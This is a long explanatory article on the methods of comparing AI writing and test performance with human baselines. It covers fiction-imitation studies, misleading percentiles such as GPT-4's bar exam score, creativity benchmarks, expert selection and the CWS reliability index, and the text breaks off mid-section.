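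In the published study, graduate students compared the AI's imitation of Junot Díaz with another student's imitation, and Díaz's real passage appeared only as a reference for judging style. The researchers left the originals out of the comparison because judges might have read them before or found them online. The study therefore does not show that AI beat the famous authors. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* nevertheless introduces the research by saying that graduate students preferred AI imitations of writers such as Díaz and Sigrid Nunez "to the writers themselves", or could not tell the difference.

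The human imitators were between 25 and 35 and accomplished for their age. Nearly all had published fiction in literary magazines, and several have since won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat them as representative of expert writers in general, partly because so many prize-winning American authors have MFAs. But even if most prize-winning authors have MFAs, very few people with MFAs will ever write at a prize-winning level. The study supports a comparison with promising early-career writers, and experienced novelists might have done better.

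The fine-tuned models also had more of each author's writing to work from than the human imitators did. Each model was trained on all of an author's published work that the team could use, which for Haruki Murakami meant 22 books. Each human writer had 20 excerpts, a description, and whatever they already knew of the author. The writers could choose whom to imitate, which should have helped them, but the difference in material may still partly explain why experts preferred the fine-tuned models on style 74 percent of the time.

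The team also asked ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts, and generated a new excerpt when the first one copied the author's words or left out part of the required content. The winning excerpts therefore came from a process with several steps and some human checking, rather than from a single model writing unaided. The result is still useful because a publisher could easily copy that process, but anyone citing it should describe the whole process.

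A 450-word excerpt, which takes about two minutes to read, is long enough to establish a voice but too short to show whether a plot holds together or a character changes convincingly. Dhillon told the University of Michigan that he expects the result for style to hold in longer work, because voice shows up quickly. He was less sure whether AI could keep a whole book coherent, which the team is studying next.

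Using the same people as writers and judges raises a further doubt, because they had a stake in the outcome even when judging colleagues' excerpts. One said afterwards that "you want to always be picking the person". If readers chose against excerpts they thought were the machine's, that would have favoured the human writers, so this bias cannot explain why the fine-tuned model won. Shared taste is harder to rule out as an explanation. Another writer compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs". If the programmes do teach a common idea of good prose, readers from those programmes may prefer such prose whether a person or a model wrote it, and magazine editors or older novelists could have chosen differently.

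The researchers also report results for each author. Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing in more than half of the choices on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and on style for 29. But these figures pool experts with general readers, who made about seven out of every eight choices, so they do not show that experts preferred the model's writing for 28 authors.

Tony Tulathimutte, who has published two books of fiction, was one of the harder authors to imitate. Dhillon attributed this partly to the small amount of training text and partly to Tulathimutte's transgressive humour, internet slang and abrupt changes of tone. The second explanation looks stronger, since the study found no relationship across authors between the amount of training text and the model's win rate.

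All the models in the study date from 2024. The fine-tuned result shows what was already possible with GPT-4o, at a median cost of $81 per author. The prompted result is weaker evidence about current models. Trained readers preferred human writing to that of the leading models of 2024, but newer models may write quite differently from the same instructions. A claim that experts still prefer human fiction to prompted AI fiction at the end of 2026 needs a new test with current models.

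### What the writers said when they found out

A few weeks after the judging, the companion paper's first author, Tuhin Chakrabarty, interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Each writer received 15 pairs of excerpts beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to one by that writer, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's. Because the writers were looking back only at pairs in which the AI excerpt was preferred, including some by prompted models, their shock does not indicate how often AI excerpts were preferred overall.

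The interviews are more useful as evidence of what the experts rewarded. One writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Another said that a reader's first reaction often takes over with short pieces "deprived of context", which favors smooth, polished writing. Both comments suggest that the format helped the AI, because a reader comparing two 400-word fragments has little reason to tolerate difficult writing that might become rewarding 50 pages later.

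Others changed their minds about what AI could do. One had often heard that AI writing relies on cliché, but concluded from the excerpts that "on a line level it's a competent writer" that is sometimes funny and understands irony. The same person noted that the excerpts were obviously not a novel.

One writer recalled being short of time and seeing the task partly as paid labour. The researchers had set no deadline and encouraged everyone to take as long as they needed, but $75 is not much for an afternoon spent imitating someone else's style. If several writers felt the same way, the baseline measures what trained writers produce for a modest fee rather than their best work, which might have beaten the model more often. The blind judgments can't show whether it would have, because the judges saw only what the writers submitted.

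### A novelist against a model of herself

Vauhini Vara, a novelist and Pulitzer finalist, wrote about the research in a *New Yorker* essay, "What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?" She also persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her own work. The model wrote its own versions of her passages from descriptions of them, and people who knew her writing tried to identify hers. Literary Hub reports that even Karan Mahajan, a novelist who teaches at Brown University and has been her friend for decades, could not tell her work from the model's.

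At least one passage came from a novel that Vara had not yet published, so readers could not recognise it or find it by searching. The larger study left out famous authors' originals because readers could have done either. Researchers could also use unpublished passages to compare fine-tuned models with the novelists they imitate, if enough novelists were willing to share unfinished work.

Vara told Literary Hub that she picked passages she thought would be tricky, including a couple she thought could pass for AI. The result therefore cannot show how often readers would confuse a typical page of hers with the model's.

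It was also an identification test, so Mahajan's mistakes show only that the model could sound like Vara to someone who knew her work well. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite Vara's essay as independent support for their findings, but while it supports their result on style, it has little bearing on the one on quality.

Mahajan and Vara disagreed about how much imitating a writer's style matters. Mahajan thought authors may care more about style than readers do, and he could imagine preferring an AI-generated Vara novel with less of her voice and a better plot. Vara objected to treating style as separable from the rest of a book. For her, the choice of language is part of how a narrator thinks and whom the narrator imagines addressing. If she is right, an experiment that fixes the events in advance and asks for a matching style leaves out much of what novelists use style to do.

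### Short stories and poems with general readers

Most of the other blind tests have relied on readers with no literary training. *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* by Sydney Sears and the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg, reports a set of experiments with short stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they rated any story higher when they were told a person had written it.

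In two further experiments, which had 905 participants in the preprint, people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing where each came from. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that four in ten participants correctly identified the chatbot's stories. These two results can both be true. If readers guess "human" for 60 percent of all stories, whatever the source, they will correctly identify 40 percent of the machine stories and 60 percent of the human ones, which averages out at 50 percent.

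People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI guessed more accurately, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction did not. Recognising machine text seems to be a separate skill that readers pick up from seeing a lot of it. But rating oneself as an expert on fiction is very different from having an MFA, so this finding is weak evidence about trained readers.

In the preprint's abstract, the researchers conclude that AI can produce "human-level creative work". Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because "human-level" here means comparable to three particular stories, as judged by members of the public. With three stories on each side, one unusually dull human story or one lucky machine story could move the averages considerably. The identification result is easier to accept because it requires only that readers couldn't reliably tell these stories apart.

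Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-expert readers poems by well-known poets and poems by AI. The readers correctly identified the source in 46.6 percent of 16,340 judgments, which is slightly worse than chance. With so many judgments, the shortfall is very unlikely to be an accident. The readers had noticed real differences but misinterpreted them. They were more likely to think a person had written the AI poems than the real ones, and they rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery concluded that these favourable ratings contributed to the mistakes. Readers seem to have assumed that a poem they liked must be by a person, so an inexperienced reader could attribute a famous poet's work to AI because it was hard to understand.

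The New York Times ran the largest of these comparisons in March 2026, as an online quiz. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54 percent preferred the AI passages. They also cite the quiz as corroboration. It fits their finding that general readers like AI prose, though people who chose to take it may be unusually interested in AI. It can't corroborate the MFA readers' verdict, because it did not single out people with their training.

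### Where expert and lay verdicts part

Expert and general readers disagreed most about how well the prompted models wrote. Looking at the same excerpts, MFA readers chose the AI's writing 27 percent of the time and general readers 57 percent. A company that tested its model on only one of these groups would have concluded either that it already wrote better than trained writers or that it was far behind them, depending on the group.

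The judges had to explain each choice in a few sentences, and their explanations show why experts and general readers differed. General readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well or was easier to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call the writing "moving" or "beautiful" without saying why. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, famous for very long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the tone was justified.

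Experts also tended to notice the same things. Two who read the same imitations of the French writer Annie Ernaux both marked one down for explaining too much. Two others, reading imitations of the memoirist Cheryl Strayed, both singled out the same image of a blue pot. General readers agreed on little. Their kappa on quality was 0.08 for the prompted excerpts, so one reader's preference was almost no help in predicting another's. The AI's 57 percent win rate among these readers reflects a slight average preference across very mixed tastes, not a shared judgment that the AI excerpts were better.

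After fine-tuning, both groups tended to prefer the AI's writing. The companion paper, which used 131 general readers and counted majority votes, found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. The larger analysis, which used 516 general readers and counted every choice separately, found a significant difference on quality, with general readers choosing the AI's writing 70 percent of the time and MFA readers 58 percent. The MFA readers' preferences had changed much more, since they chose the AI's writing 27 percent of the time before fine-tuning, when general readers already liked it.

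Which group to believe depends on the claim. Chakrabarty and colleagues were mainly interested in copyright law, where it matters whether machine-written books will take sales from human authors. General readers are more useful for that question because they are more like the people who buy books. The MFA readers are better judges of whether a model writes as well as trained writers, and they reached opposite conclusions about the prompted models and the fine-tuned one.

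## How percentiles and human averages mislead

The fiction studies had to recruit writers and then pay other people to read their work. Using a test that people have already taken is much cheaper. A developer gives the model the test, looks up its score in a table of human results and reports a percentile. But the table was compiled for another purpose, and the people in it are often not experts.

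### What a percentile measures

A score's percentile is the percentage of the norm group who scored below it. If the norm group is 1,000 people and 900 of them score below 65 on a test, a score of 65 is at the 90th percentile.

When scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), anyone can estimate a score's percentile from the group's mean and standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. Subtracting the mean from the score and dividing by the standard deviation gives a number that a standard table converts to a percentile.

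A percentile means little unless the reader knows who was in the comparison group. If a model's essay gets 65 marks and is compared with students whose marks have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, near the 93rd percentile. Compared with lecturers whose marks have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, the same essay is only 0.625 standard deviations above the mean, near the 73rd percentile.

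The same gain in marks also raises an essay's percentile by different amounts, depending on where it starts. Among the students, going from 50 to 55 marks moves an essay from the 50th percentile to the 69th, while going from 70 to 75 moves it only from the 98th to the 99th. Percentiles are therefore a poor way to estimate ability at the top of a profession, where even large differences in ability barely change the percentile.

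### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-documented case of a misleading percentile concerns GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put that at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a GPT-4 score of 297 from the researchers who ran the test on the July 2022 exam.

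The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the one it reported for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace it. An early draft by the researchers who ran the test mentioned an online percentile chart. A chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam fits, since it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

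GPT-4 beat 90 percent of February bar exam takers, a group in which people who have failed before are heavily overrepresented. States hold the exam in July and February, and many people who take it in February have already failed in July. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who took it in February 2021 were repeaters. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July.

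Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups. Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and other written tasks, so he also calculated a separate percentile for each half.

| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
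| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile in the bottom row follows from two of Martínez's estimates: of every 100 first-time takers, 31 score below 270, the usual pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. So 69 pass, and 31 of those (62 minus 31), or 45 percent, score below GPT-4. The abstract of his paper gives the 48th percentile instead, but his detailed results list that percentile for a score of 300.

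The recalculated figures are also estimates. The July row relies on a 2018 chart for an Illinois exam that was similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam. For the two rows below it, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and that essay marks have the same mean and spread as multiple-choice marks. The percentiles could be off by several points, but removing people who failed is bound to lower GPT-4's rank, because they all scored below it. The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

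The right row of the table depends on the claim being made. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers in general, and with those who passed if the comparison is to actual lawyers. Lawyers spend far more time writing than answering multiple-choice questions, so the most relevant figure for comparing GPT-4 with them is probably the 15th percentile.

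Even that figure may be too high. Some of the researchers, who were lawyers, graded the essays themselves, and at first they knew which ones were GPT-4's. They did not report using an official marking guide or having training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose marks had not been published. Martínez calculates that if they gave GPT-4 nine points too many, its essays would fall below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

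He had no such doubts about the multiple-choice score, which he reproduced almost exactly. But the score depended on the prompt. When told only to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right, which is the 48th percentile among those who passed. After seeing sample questions with worked answers, it got 79.5 percent right and reached the 82nd percentile.

### The top 1 percent, and the average of the top half

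A few months after GPT-4's launch, the University of Montana announced that AI could match "the top 1% of human thinkers" on a standard test of creativity (Shimek, 2023, *UM Research*). The announcement described a study, *The originality of machines*, in which Guzik, Byrge and Gilde gave GPT-4 the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. These tests score people on the number, variety and originality of their ideas. The researchers sent eight sets of GPT-4's answers to the company that marks the tests, along with answers from 24 of Guzik's students.

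The company's scorers did not know that AI was involved, which was a good precaution. But according to SciTechDaily, the norm group was 2,700 American college students who had taken the tests in 2016, so the top 1 percent is 27 students. The result supports the claim that GPT-4 gave more original answers than nearly all college students on this test, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 would compare with working novelists or scientists. The "top 1%" figure also leaves out a difference noted by The Decoder, that GPT-4 did slightly worse on variety than on the other two measures.

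The largest human comparison so far uses a simpler test, the Divergent Association Task. People list ten words that are as different as possible, and software calculates how far apart the words are in meaning. "Rosemary" and "prickle", for example, are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the human average, but none beat the average of the more creative half.

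GPT-4 did get past the middle of the human range. At a setting that makes its choice of words more random, it averaged 85.6, higher than 72 percent of people. The average of the top half is a much harder target than the middle, near the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. A model at the 72nd percentile therefore falls short of that average, even though it outscores everyone in the bottom half and 44 percent of the top half.

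GPT-4's score of 85.6 ranks differently against other groups of people. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an earlier comparison using the same task, reports a human mean of 76.95 and a standard deviation of 6.13, which would put GPT-4 near the 92nd percentile. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a mean of 80.86 and a standard deviation of 6.58 for a pooled sample of 26,585 people from 159 countries, which would put GPT-4 near the 76th. Small differences in how the teams scored the lists may explain some of the gap.

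One experiment can support opposite conclusions about whether AI outperforms people, depending on the ability of the people it is compared with. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) asked people and GPT for unusual uses of a shoe and a fork. GPT's ideas were slightly more original than those of less creative people and much less original than those of highly creative people, a gap four times as large.

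In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on five creativity tasks, where the best person still outscored the best model. But a single top scorer is an unreliable baseline, because a larger sample would probably have included someone better.

Models do better in some other comparisons. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of models clearly beat teams of people on six practical problems, according to human judges who did not know which ideas came from AI. The judges rated both usefulness and novelty, whereas software that measures distance between words captures only novelty.

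Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude from their results that fears of AI replacing creative professionals are premature. That may have been true of the models they tested, but their data can't establish it, because they did not know their participants' occupations and because listing ten unrelated words is not the work creative professionals are paid to do.

### Old norms and perfect scores

Norms go out of date when the test or the people taking it change. The February chart behind the bar exam claim was more than three years older than the exam GPT-4 took, and Illinois had replaced its exam with the Uniform Bar Exam in between. The Torrance norms were seven years old. It is hard to know whether outdated norms distorted either result, but readers can look for the year the norm group took the test. A percentile deserves less trust if the report doesn't give that year.

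Percentiles also mislead when a model gets the maximum score. GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 on AP Biology, an exam that American high school students take for college credit. OpenAI's chart put this at only the 85th percentile, because 15 percent of students also get a 5. GPT-4 could not have scored higher, so its percentile reflects how many students get the top score, and a professional biologist would have got the same 5. A very high score is hard to interpret without knowing how many people reached the maximum.

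### One number for uneven abilities

*PainterBench* (2026) compared drawings by 14 AI models with 300 drawings by people. The average AI drawing was at the 83rd human percentile for creativity and the 36th for how easily a viewer could recognise its subject. Averaging the two would put the models near the 60th percentile, which describes neither ability.

AI's performance is also uneven on product ideas. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) found that raters thought AI's ideas were more original, more useful and more worth investing in than people's, but less feasible. Whether AI or people did better overall could depend on how much feasibility matters to the person judging.

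Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that careless averaging is only part of the problem. They reject the common picture of intelligence as a line that runs from below human, through "human-level", to superhuman. One objection is that the human mark on this line keeps moving. People once saw mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect, but stopped counting it when machines achieved it. They also think it arbitrary to treat human strengths as the standard, since people are poor at many things that other animals and machines do easily.

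They understand intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Their main argument is that there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Equally plausible formulas for an overall score can therefore produce very different results.

The weight given to each quality can change which essay gets the higher average score. Suppose a writer's essay gets 6 for clarity and 7 for originality, and a model's gets 9 and 5. If both qualities count equally, the model wins by 7 to 6.5. If originality counts double, the writer wins by 6.7 to 6.3.

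Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. One high score or one absurd mistake therefore can't establish whether a model has broad ability.

*AGC-Bench*, however, contains some evidence that a single score is a reasonable way to rank models against each other. Across 83 models, a single factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation in scores over six kinds of creative work, from storytelling to humour, so a model that is good at one kind is usually good at the others. But Beaty and colleagues also found that people's creative abilities are less closely correlated than models' are. A model and a person with the same overall score could therefore have quite different strengths.

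Some overall scores are defensible despite the weighting argument. An editor who cares twice as much about originality as about clarity has a reason to give originality double the weight, and can state that reason. Readers have reason to distrust a total when they can't see its parts and weights.

### When a test measures something else in a machine

A test score is useful mainly for what else it predicts. People who do well on IQ puzzles tend to do well at some other things too, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is a fact about humans. The same score from a model may not predict the same abilities.

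The Torrance tests give people credit for having many ideas. People run out of ideas and get tired, so a long list is some evidence of an inventive mind, but a model can produce a long list with almost no effort. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how far a text departs from what is typical on Earth, has the same problem with length. Models outscored people, but the benchmark rewards elaboration as well as originality, and elaboration takes people much longer than it takes models. *AlienBench* warns against treating its human scores as a final baseline.

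The word-list test has a version of the problem that is easy to miss unless many lists are compared. GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70 percent of its lists and "elephant" in 60 percent, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent. The software scores each list separately, so it does not penalise a model for giving nearly the same answer hundreds of times. Repetition doesn't fully explain GPT-4's success, because its scores rose when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used settings that made it repeat itself less. But 500 lists from one model are clearly not like lists from 500 people.

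Models may also have seen the test questions, or the answers, in training. *Neo-Classic* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with classical Chinese poetry. Models can identify who wrote famous old poems, but those poems and commentary on them are widely available online. The team collected 1,406 recent poems in the same strict forms, most of them by university students and young scholars, and set the same kinds of questions about them. On identifying authors and matching the two lines of a couplet, the models did roughly 20 to 50 percent worse than on historical poems, while human experts did about equally well on both.

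About a fifth of the new poems had modern themes such as city life and gaming, so unfamiliar subject matter may explain some of the drop. Still, the comparison with people is a good way to detect memorisation, because if the new questions were harder, the experts' scores should have fallen too. Anyone who suspects a model has seen a test can write new questions in the same style and give them to both the model and people.

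### When people in the norm group use AI

Percentiles may become harder to interpret as more people rely on AI. In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Jay Olson, who developed the word-list test, wonders whether using these models will make highly creative people's ideas less creative. The creativity studies described here do not answer that question.

People's use of AI could raise or lower a model's percentile. Say a model scores 70 on a test where people averaged 60 before AI, with a standard deviation of 10, which puts it at the 84th percentile. If a new norm group gets help from AI and averages 65, the model drops to the 69th. If people instead lose practice and average 55 when working alone, the model rises to the 93rd without having improved. Anyone collecting norms now should therefore record whether people used AI during the test and, ideally, how much they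 use it otherwise.

### A fixed standard, and who sets it

Martínez's recalculation left one claim about GPT-4 intact, that it passed the exam. Its score of 298 was 28 points above the usual pass mark, and he accepts that the essay scores would have to be wildly wrong to change that. A pass mark is fixed, so the result doesn't depend on how many repeaters sat the exam in February.

*EuroExec*, the test of executive questions discussed earlier, applies a fixed standard to open-ended work. Its 47 experts based the 413 questions on business cases they had worked on. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain has to choose between three plans for growth and wants a one-page memo for the board. The expert who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Two other experts marked each answer without knowing who or what had produced it, using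 the checklist and a 1-to-5 scale for qualities such as reasoning and communication. To pass, an answer had to meet at least 60 percent of the checklist and score at least 3 on the scale.

The experts wrote their own answers to only 33 of the 413 questions. The paper's abstract compares their near-perfect results with the best model's solve rate on all 413, but a fair comparison uses the same 33 for both.

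| | Questions | Solve rate | Checklist met | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 413 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 |
| Human experts | 33 | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |

On the same questions, the gap in solve rate is 53 points. The experts had a large advantage, however, because each was answering questions they had written themselves and knew what was on the checklist. The checklist for the grocery memo includes a comparison of labour costs with and without the move into Italy, which the question does not ask for. A capable executive who had not seen the checklist might well leave that out of a one-page memo.

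The experts led by only 0.29 points on the 1-to-5 scores, which are less tied to the checklist. They came first in 74 percent of the rankings against all six models (a win rate, which is different from a percentile). The experts' answers seem to have been better, but the solve rates probably exaggerate the difference.

The questions were also selected to be hard for AI. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each one, and another model graded its answers. If the answers met more than 60 percent of the checklist on average, the expert had to rewrite the question or the checklist. This took about 30 attempts per question. Nobody checked whether the questions were equally hard for people. An executive therefore can't use a solve rate of 39.4 percent to estimate what share of ordinary business questions the model could handle.

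The solve rate also depends on the pass mark. Claude Fable 5 met 61.9 percent of the checklist on average across all the questions, just above the 60 percent required, so a slightly stricter or more lenient rule could change its solve rate considerably. The experts averaged almost 95 percent, so theirs would hardly change. The markers' judgment also adds some uncertainty. Their checklist marks correlated at 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and their 1-to-5 scores at only 0.29. Two experts gave one answer to the grocery question almost the same checklist mark, 2 and 1.5 out of 8, but one gave it 5 for communication and the other gave it 2.

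A stronger version of *EuroExec* would have one group of experts write the questions and checklists, and a different group, who had never seen the checklists, answer the questions. Claude Fable 5's 39.4 percent would be close to professional level if the second group solved 45 percent, and far below it if they solved 90 percent.

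## Choosing the experts

Researchers should start by writing the claim they want to test in one sentence, naming the comparison group precisely enough for someone to list its members. One such claim is "The model writes 2,000-word essays in ethics as well as people who have published in one of these 15 ethics journals since 2022." Researchers can collect the names from the journals' websites, pick 60 at random and invite them. "The model writes as well as top philosophers" is too vague, because different people would list different philosophers.

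It is best to write the sentence describing the experts before recruiting anyone. Researchers who start with whoever is available will be tempted to describe them generously afterwards, and "expert" is vague enough to cover both a recent graduate and a Nobel laureate.

### How to tell whether someone is an expert

Some professions have no convenient list of practitioners, and most lists include people who do poor work. So researchers also check candidates individually, usually through credentials, track record, colleagues' opinions or a qualifying task.

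Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to check. *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, generally required its consultants to have an MBA and either two years at one of seven named firms, such as McKinsey, or four years at a firm outside that list. Its physicists and chemists needed a PhD from one of the world's top 100 universities. Such credentials show that a selective institution once chose someone, but not how good that person's work is now, and two people with the same PhD can write very differently.

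A track record is closer to the work itself. OpenAI based its claim about "top industry professionals" on its GDPval test, and *GDPval* (2025) explains how the company chose its experts. They needed at least four years in their occupation and a history of recognition, promotion and management, and they had 14 years' experience on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. This demanding screen supports calling them experienced and successful, but calling them "top" would require evidence that they do better work than most of their colleagues. Promotion is only indirect evidence of that, since people also get promoted for being good at managing others.

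Colleagues' opinions, which were used to choose the Dennett experts, may reflect reputation more than ability. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this at six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The specialists rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on factual questions about their field, then answered five to ten of them. Self-ratings closely matched colleagues' ratings, even in workshops where most people had just met and had heard each other speak for about a minute. Specialists with more years of experience got higher ratings, but the ratings did not reliably predict who answered accurately.

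Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them, which may be slightly too strong. The workshops had only 13 to 25 people each, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. In the final round, four of the six correlations were clearly in the expected direction, and one narrowly missed that threshold. Reputation may therefore help identify accurate people, though much less than the specialists assumed. Nobody has shown that it is a better guide for essays than for factual questions.

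A qualifying task shows what candidates can do. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), another test of professional work, interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes and paid the strongest to complete a one- to two-hour assessment. It tested whether they could write prompts and marking guides, which was the job they were applying for. Baseliners should likewise do a small version of the task they will face. A philosopher might write 500 words on an unrelated question, and two specialists would read the answer without knowing who wrote it.

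Screening changes who the baseline describes. If 60 ethicists apply and researchers keep the 30 with the best samples, the baseline represents the better half of the applicants, and the study must say so. To describe the profession as it is, researchers should exclude only people who clearly can't or won't do the work, and report how many they excluded.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

The specialists who read those samples also need checking, and there is no answer key to check them against. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that this is usual, because people need experts most where no external standard exists. It explores the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which requires only that a reader score the same cases twice.

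Good readers give different scores to different essays, and similar scores to the same essay on different days. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, give the formula:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination measures how much a reader's scores vary between essays, and inconsistency measures how much they vary between two readings of the same essay. Here are invented scores out of 10 from two readers, who each read four essays twice, a month apart.

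| Essay | Reader A, first | Reader A, second | Reader B, first | Reader B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Reader A's averages for the four essays are 4.5, 6, 7.5 and 9, and the overall average is 6.75. The squared distances of the essay averages from the overall average add up to 11.25. Doubling this, because each essay has two scores, gives 22.5, and dividing by the number of essays minus one gives a discrimination of 7.5. The squared distances of the scores from their own essay's average add up to 1, and dividing by the number of essays gives an inconsistency of 0.25. Reader A's index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or 7.5 / 0.25 = 30. The same steps give Reader B 3 / 2.25, or about 1.3. Someone who scored at random would typically get around 1, so Reader B's scores are of little use for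 judging the essays. A single reading would not have revealed this, because both readers gave the same scores the first time.

Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks where they could also measure accuracy. They ranked 20 students on mental arithmetic and 12 golfers on putting, once by the index and once by how close they came to the right answer or the target. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, which is fairly impressive given that the index uses neither the right answers nor the position of the target.

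But a high index does not prove that a reader is good. Someone who gave each essay one point for every 200 words would be perfectly consistent without judging its quality. The index can also fail to separate experts from beginners. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. The index is therefore most useful for finding erratic readers like Reader B.

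It can't certify baseliners because Weiss and colleagues limit it to behaviour that people can repeat and researchers can quantify, which they say excludes an artist's creation, for example. A novelist can't meaningfully write the same story twice, and writing very different stories is not a sign of skill.

### Why the best are hard to sample

Even a well-chosen sample of professionals will probably contain none of the very best. Suppose researchers draw 28 people at random from a profession, the number of writers in the largest fiction study. Each person has a 99 percent chance of being outside the top 1 percent, so the chance that all 28 are outside it is 0.99^28, or about 75 percent. To raise the chance of including at least one person from the top 1 percent from about 25 percent to 95 percent, the researchers would need 299 people.

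Missing the best experts matters more in fields where they are far ahead of everyone else. O'Boyle and Aguinis studied the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a few people achieved far more than a bell curve would predict. Among more than 25,000 researchers, a bell curve predicted about 35 with ten or more publications, but there were 460. Publications measure output, and the quality of essays or novels may be spread differently. But if it is spread in a similar way, the average of a small sample could depend heavily on whether it included a star.

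Researchers who want to compare a model with the best people therefore have to invite those people by name. They need a fixed rule for whom to invite, such as everyone shortlisted for two particular prizes in the past ten years. Otherwise they can keep inviting people until they find some who suit them.

The two methods support different conclusions. A random sample of published ethicists supports claims about published ethicists in general, but not about the best of them. Essays by eight invited leaders support claims about those eight, and about everyone who meets the same selection rule if most of those people agreed to take part. They provide very little evidence about the rest of the profession. The test against Patricio Pron was of the second kind, so its result is about Pron.

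### The average, the median and the best attempt

When several people have done the task, the way researchers combine their results into a standard can determine whether the model beats it. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists four and a half hours to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19 percent, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a model now long out of date, solved 22 percent. But the eight teams together solved 35 percent, counting every problem that at least one team got right.

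The combined figure gave people eight attempts at each problem and the model one, which Epoch AI thought made it too generous. Epoch AI thought the average was too harsh because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Extra attempts help models too. In Epoch AI's repeated runs on FrontierMath, GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems with one attempt, 35 percent with two and 43 percent with eight.

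The same effect appears when judges score essays. If quality follows a bell curve, two attempts differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the better one averages about half of that, 0.56, above the mean. The advantage grows with the number of attempts. The last column uses the imaginary lecturers from the discussion of percentiles, whose marks have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8.

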